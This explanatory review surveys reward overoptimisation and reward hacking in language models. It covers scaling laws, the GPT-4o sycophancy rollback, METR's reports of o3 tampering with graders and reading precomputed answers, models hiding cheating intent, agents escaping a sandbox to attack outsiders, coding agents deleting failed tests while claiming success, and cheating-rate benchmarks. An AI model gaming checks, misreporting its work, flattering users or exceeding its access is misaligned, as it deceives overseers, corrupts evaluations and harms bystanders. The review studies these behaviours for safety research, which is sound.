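One might suppose that the proxy is merely noisy, and that optimisation selects responses whose scores are too high by luck. This does happen, but it cannot account for the fall. Let the proxy score be the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected gold score of a response with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is then

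$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}\,\hat{x}.$$

If the signal and noise in the proxy score have equal variance, the gold score rises on average by half as much as the proxy score, so the responses improve but are worse than their proxy scores suggest.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may give an absurdly long answer an even higher score. They had seen policies produce very long answers where short ones would have been better. If so, larger reward models have a lower $\beta$ because they score unfamiliar responses more accurately. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not separate this cause from others.

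The argument about noise also depends on extreme errors being rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are relatively common, a policy can earn an enormous proxy reward while being no better than the one it started from. It only has to produce a wildly overrated response occasionally, which barely changes its behaviour and so incurs little KL penalty. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, a weaker penalty allows the true reward to grow without limit.

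Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. They also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. If 1% of responses had used the best result, KL divergence would have risen by more than 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. But they acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of quality, so light tails do not guarantee safety.

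### The same curve without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods train the language model itself to make preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation still occurs without a separate reward model. They applied three such methods to summarising Reddit posts, using three model sizes and seven strengths of KL restraint. They used GPT-4 to measure how often the resulting summaries beat those in the dataset.

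Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. When this movement was only loosely restrained, most runs peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic in $d$, the form they had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support the rise and fall in quality more strongly than they support either formula.

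For example, suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. Any model that makes A and B equally likely minimises the DPO loss. One such model gives each half the time. Another always gives C, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so they leave much more room for models that favour unjudged responses. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without a separate reward model.

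Model size had a clearer effect here. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest, with 6.9 billion, overoptimised less, and hardly at all under one method. In DPO the language model also serves as its own reward model, so a larger model may overoptimise less because it is a larger policy or because it is a larger reward model. The result therefore does not contradict the earlier finding on policy size.

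### How much feedback supports how much optimisation

Gao and colleagues showed that more comparisons help but found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one by treating the problem as picking the best of many random draws. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ exceeds the average by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses and, in their model, carries no information about any others. No method can therefore do better than choosing the best of those $2M$. A KL budget of $K$ nats imposes a separate limit, and the smaller of the two applies:

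$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also proved that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of this limit.

The law implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With a smaller budget, developers don't make full use of their data, and with a larger one, they risk overoptimisation. The law also implies that returns to data diminish quickly. If every response is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 38%.

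To test the law, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain possible with each proxy closely followed the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, the square root explained 99.2% of the variation, but plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so that case hardly distinguishes the two. For the two larger proxies, the square root predicted significantly better when the labels were noiseless. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing responses, so they don't show whether the law holds when a policy is trained.

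### Is a model a fair substitute for people?

All of these measurements use a model to judge true quality. If the gold model and the proxy share a mistake, that mistake counts as success. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may be too alike for the results to carry over to people.

The best reply is *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used real human preferences. As training raised the learned reward, the model's win rate against a rival first rose and then fell. The study also tested whether simulated annotators would reproduce this pattern. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, but did not reproduce the fall. A pool of 13 varied simulated annotators, with a quarter of their answers flipped at random, did reproduce it. A model judge can therefore make overoptimisation look milder than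 it is. But inconsistent labels cannot be the whole cause, because Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell even though their labels were perfectly consistent.

The objection has more force against finer comparisons. Raychev and colleagues used a gold model trained on Reddit votes to compare two ways of building judges. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were better at predicting the gold model's verdicts on existing stories, but policies trained with them had lower peak gold scores in seven of eight settings. When a different model compared some of the resulting stories, the method with the higher peak gold scores won only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy at its peak gold score began with the same line, so a gold model can evidently reward a formula that few readers would want to read repeatedly.

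There is good evidence that people's approval also rises and then falls, but not that it follows these formulas. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences among the things still to be tested.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The chatbot had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and reported that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

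OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users in the trial liked it. The rollout finished on 25 April, and the company began to reverse it three days later.

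The episode shows that a system can do well on measures of approval while getting worse by its developer's own standards. It does not confirm the laboratory curve, because OpenAI published no series of scores showing quality rise and then fall, and it changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI also changed the mix of rewards, so the trouble may have come from overweighting one signal rather than from optimising a fixed reward for too long.

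The cause also differs from the one Gao and colleagues measured. They studied proxies that failed to predict the gold model's labels, and left out the possibility that the labels themselves don't reflect what people want. OpenAI acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would still favour flattery. Similarly, a reward model that predicted the evaluator's judgments perfectly would have rewarded the hand in front of the camera. The trial could not reliably expose the problem either, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

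## Do reasoning models cheat on tasks they understand?

Some reasoning models (language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in text before answering) do cheat on tasks they understand. In 2025 evaluators caught such models cheating on programming tasks. When asked, one model often acknowledged that its plan was not what the user wanted. Later work found that reasoning training makes cheating more common and that telling models not to cheat only partly helps. Published rates range from under 1% of runs to every run, depending on the model, the task and what counts as cheating.

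### METR's tests of o3

The organisation METR tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described cheating by several models, chiefly OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and a grader would time the program and check its output against a correct answer. o3's code searched the running grader for the answer the grader had already computed and returned that. It also switched off a step that the timing depended on, so the program appeared to be correct and to take almost no time. In another task, o3 replaced the grader with a version that always gave a perfect score.

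METR drew its figures from two collections of software and AI research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. On RE-Bench, staff inspected runs with abnormally high scores, found cheating in three families of tasks, and then read every o3 run in those families. Many HCAST tasks are scored only as pass or fail, so cheating does not produce an unusual score. For HCAST, METR had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read the transcripts and report suspicious behaviour. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people reviewed the flagged runs.

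METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs and about 30% of its RE-Bench runs, a rate more than 43 times as high. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR's main explanation is that o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. Part of the gap could come from how METR looked for cheating, because reading every run turned up far more cases than checking high scores did, and METR did not read every HCAST run.

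The true rates may be higher. METR tried both methods on the same RE-Bench runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found five cases of cheating. Both methods caught the same two cases, the model reading transcripts caught two more, and the check on high scores caught the fifth. Both may have missed others.

Some cases were also hard to classify. In one task, o3 often assumed that it could read stored answers to a set of programming problems and wrote code to do so, but there were no stored answers. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit learned in training, but acknowledged that it might not be cheating.

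People working on METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. The comparison is not quite fair, because people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

### Did o3 know it was cheating?

METR asked o3 whether a cheating plan it had produced matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR contrasts o3 with the CoastRunners boat, which had no way of knowing what its designers intended. Ignorance is a much less plausible explanation for o3's cheating.

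The ten answers are weaker evidence than they first appear, because METR asked the question after o3 had written the plan, and a model may recognise a problem only when someone asks about it. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hack did fit the user's intention. The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence. In a pilot with METR, OpenAI ran a classifier over o3's private reasoning on a subset of 2,752 past queries and shared the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random ones. METR's reviewers confirmed that the flagged reasoning discussed reward hacking, in much the same terms as o3's visible output.

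Another possibility is that o3 understood the request but treated the test as a game in which unconventional solutions were fair. METR tried to rule this out by adding instructions to one task. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results:

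| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per version, the difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs, which is too small to tell which instruction works best. None of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. The Alzheimer's version tests the game explanation most directly because it gives the task a serious purpose, but METR expects that o3 could tell the scenario was contrived.

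*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* (2025) tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios and found that their behaviour was highly sensitive to changes in the prompt. This sensitivity matters for interpreting a 2025 chess study by Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, in which reasoning models gamed the task they were given. One objection is that the prompt left the permitted actions unclear, so a model may have misread the task rather than knowingly broken the rules. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, add that the study covered only a single toy setting.

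Tests with explicit rules largely avoid this objection. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated computer system. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, each task had clear rules and a defined route to the solution, yet all five models tried shortcuts or prohibited actions. *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which made 67 attempts in 475 runs. A configuration error made one task impossible, and the model kept looking for a way through until its attempts to reach outside internet services set off a security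 alert.

These models were less open about cheating than o3. The news site CyberScoop reports that they did not acknowledge it, and that fewer than half said it was wrong when a user challenged them. Asking a model whether it cheated is therefore a poor way to find out, even when the rules were clear.

### Where the habit comes from

METR's scores did not feed back into o3's training, so its cheating there was reward hacking only in the loose sense. METR infers that o3 had learned to cheat earlier, when cheating earned reward. OpenAI had already seen another model learn to cheat this way while training a reasoning model comparable to o1 and o3-mini, as its *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes. The model received partly written software and had to make it pass a set of unit tests, small programs that each check one part of the code.

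During training, the model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all of its training environments. Each time, the hacking rate rose sharply until OpenAI's staff noticed and fixed the bugs that allowed it, then dropped steeply. In one example from the company's experiments, a model reasoned that it could add a function to skip every test, then added it.

OpenAI used GPT-4o to detect reward hacking by reading a model's reasoning along with its actions. This worked far better than reading the actions alone, because the plan to cheat often appeared explicitly in the reasoning, in phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI also found that penalising a model for what appears in its reasoning can lead it to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

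This shows that one company's model learned to cheat in training, but not that reasoning training in general makes models cheat elsewhere. To test that, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model can game the specification. In a data-entry task, one file is empty and a program checks only the format of the answers, so a model can pass by inventing a summary of the missing article. A sales assistant that is short of its quota can record an invalid sale. Two coding settings, one easy and one hard, include a test that expects the wrong output. Two multiple-choice settings offer a high score for a wrong answer or a harmful action.

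The last two settings compare a model's behaviour under two conditions, because a single choice would be little evidence of gaming. In one, a customer service agent has to give every customer a link for rating its performance. If it left the link out for 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate would be the difference, 20%. In the other, an email assistant counts as gaming if it hides a message recommending its own replacement more often than a message recommending that a different assistant be replaced.

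Every leading model the researchers tested gamed most of the settings at least occasionally. Grok 4 gamed the most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 the least. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared four pairs of open models from before and after it, such as DeepSeek V3 and R1. The later model gamed more in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a model that had gamed 10% of the time would now do so about 13% to 27% of the time.

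The OLMo pair had the smallest increase, and its earlier model had already been trained on the written reasoning of two reasoning models. The smallest increase among the other three pairs was 56%. Gaming rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because reasoning training relies heavily on coding problems.

Some of this rise may reflect greater ability to cheat more than greater willingness. In complicated settings such as data entry, the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough to cheat. This explanation fits the multiple-choice settings less well, since choosing a bad answer takes little skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also could not tell whether the models had been rewarded for specific hacks or had picked up a general style of reasoning that leads to them. Rogero describes an experiment that points to the grader as the cause. OpenAI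 and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, trained o3 to hold particular beliefs about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 favoured the grader, increasingly so as its reasoning training went on.

More time to reason should help models reconsider if they cheat on impulse, but give them more opportunity to cheat if they plan it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found weak evidence for planning. All six models they tested gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming, and the two Claude models gamed at least as much without reasoning as with it.

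Two remedies reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. Letting models opt out of impossible tasks, for example by skipping a question, brought gaming in data entry below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. This worked less well in the coding settings, and across all the impossible tasks it had little effect on the Google and Anthropic models or slightly increased their gaming. Telling models not to use a particular exploit lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low, but developers can only forbid exploits that someone has thought of. These prohibitions appear more effective than METR's general appeals to o3, although the models and tasks differed.

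### Does cheating lead to worse conduct?

METR considered the cheating it saw relatively benign, because o3 described its methods openly and its code usually failed in obvious ways. A more serious concern is that a model rewarded for cheating may learn to misbehave in general. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) among studies showing that rewarding certain hacks can lead to more harmful behaviour.

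Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) similarly found, in Rogero's summary, that models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, to disrupt monitoring and to sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, worked better. A model that hacks is then following its instructions, so training does not reward it for disobeying them. Rogero cautions that researchers do not understand well why this works, and that it has known gaps.

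A separate Anthropic experiment found that a model can become more prone to cheating without being rewarded for it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents that described Claude as a habitual reward hacker but gave no demonstrations of the behaviour. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents describing a Claude that never hacks lowered it to 3.5%. The first set of documents also made a smaller model more deceptive. That model tried to overwrite the tests for its code in 0.09% of attempts, compared with 0.02% without the documents.

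Realistic further training removed nearly all of the increase in deception and test overwriting, though a slight increase in ordinary reward hacking remained. This is more reassuring than MacDiarmid and colleagues' result, but the two experiments induced the behavior differently, and training on descriptions of cheating may have a less lasting effect than repeatedly rewarding it. Hu and colleagues also used far more text on the subject than a model would normally encounter, and they call their work preliminary.

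Cheating can also spread between agents without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty. These results cover only the spread of cheating, so they do not show that cheating leads to sabotage or other kinds of deception.

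However, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Because this attempt to cheat harmed outsiders, it is hard to call benign, even if the agents were only trying to get a better score.

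Similar behaviour occurs in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misreporting of success in around 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring in a similar share. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said the conversion was complete.

### How often do current models cheat?

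The broadest recent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. It gives 20 models a set of ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which each one cheated. The scenarios are private, to keep them out of training data. These are some of the results, as given by Gray Swan and Faisal:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
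|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, which shows that a capable model need not cheat at high rates. Studies disagree on whether capability itself raises or lowers the rate. AISI found no relationship, according to CyberScoop. Among the studies Rogero reviews, some found more cheating in stronger models, while *SpecBench* found less.

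GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is close to the 0.7% that METR found for o3 on HCAST, but the tasks were too different for these figures to be evidence that the two models cheat about equally often. METR used demanding software and research problems, some with the scoring code in plain view, while Gray Swan used ordinary work. The choice of tasks can affect the cheating rate more than the choice of model, since METR's figures for o3 range from 0.7% to 100% depending on the task.

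The two organisations also count different things. METR looks for attempts to get a high score by illegitimate means. Gray Swan counts these too, along with cases where an agent crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that was asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

Studies also differ in how they detect cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable, and proposes planting known loopholes in tasks so that a program can record when an agent uses one. The US standards agency NIST cautions that its counts of cheating reflect what its current tool detects and are not absolute claims about any model.

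The difficulty is clearest in OpenAI's record. Rogero notes that in June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. By December, OpenAI's models had the four lowest rates in Gray Swan's table. OpenAI may have improved its training in between, but the models and the tests both changed, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference came from each change.
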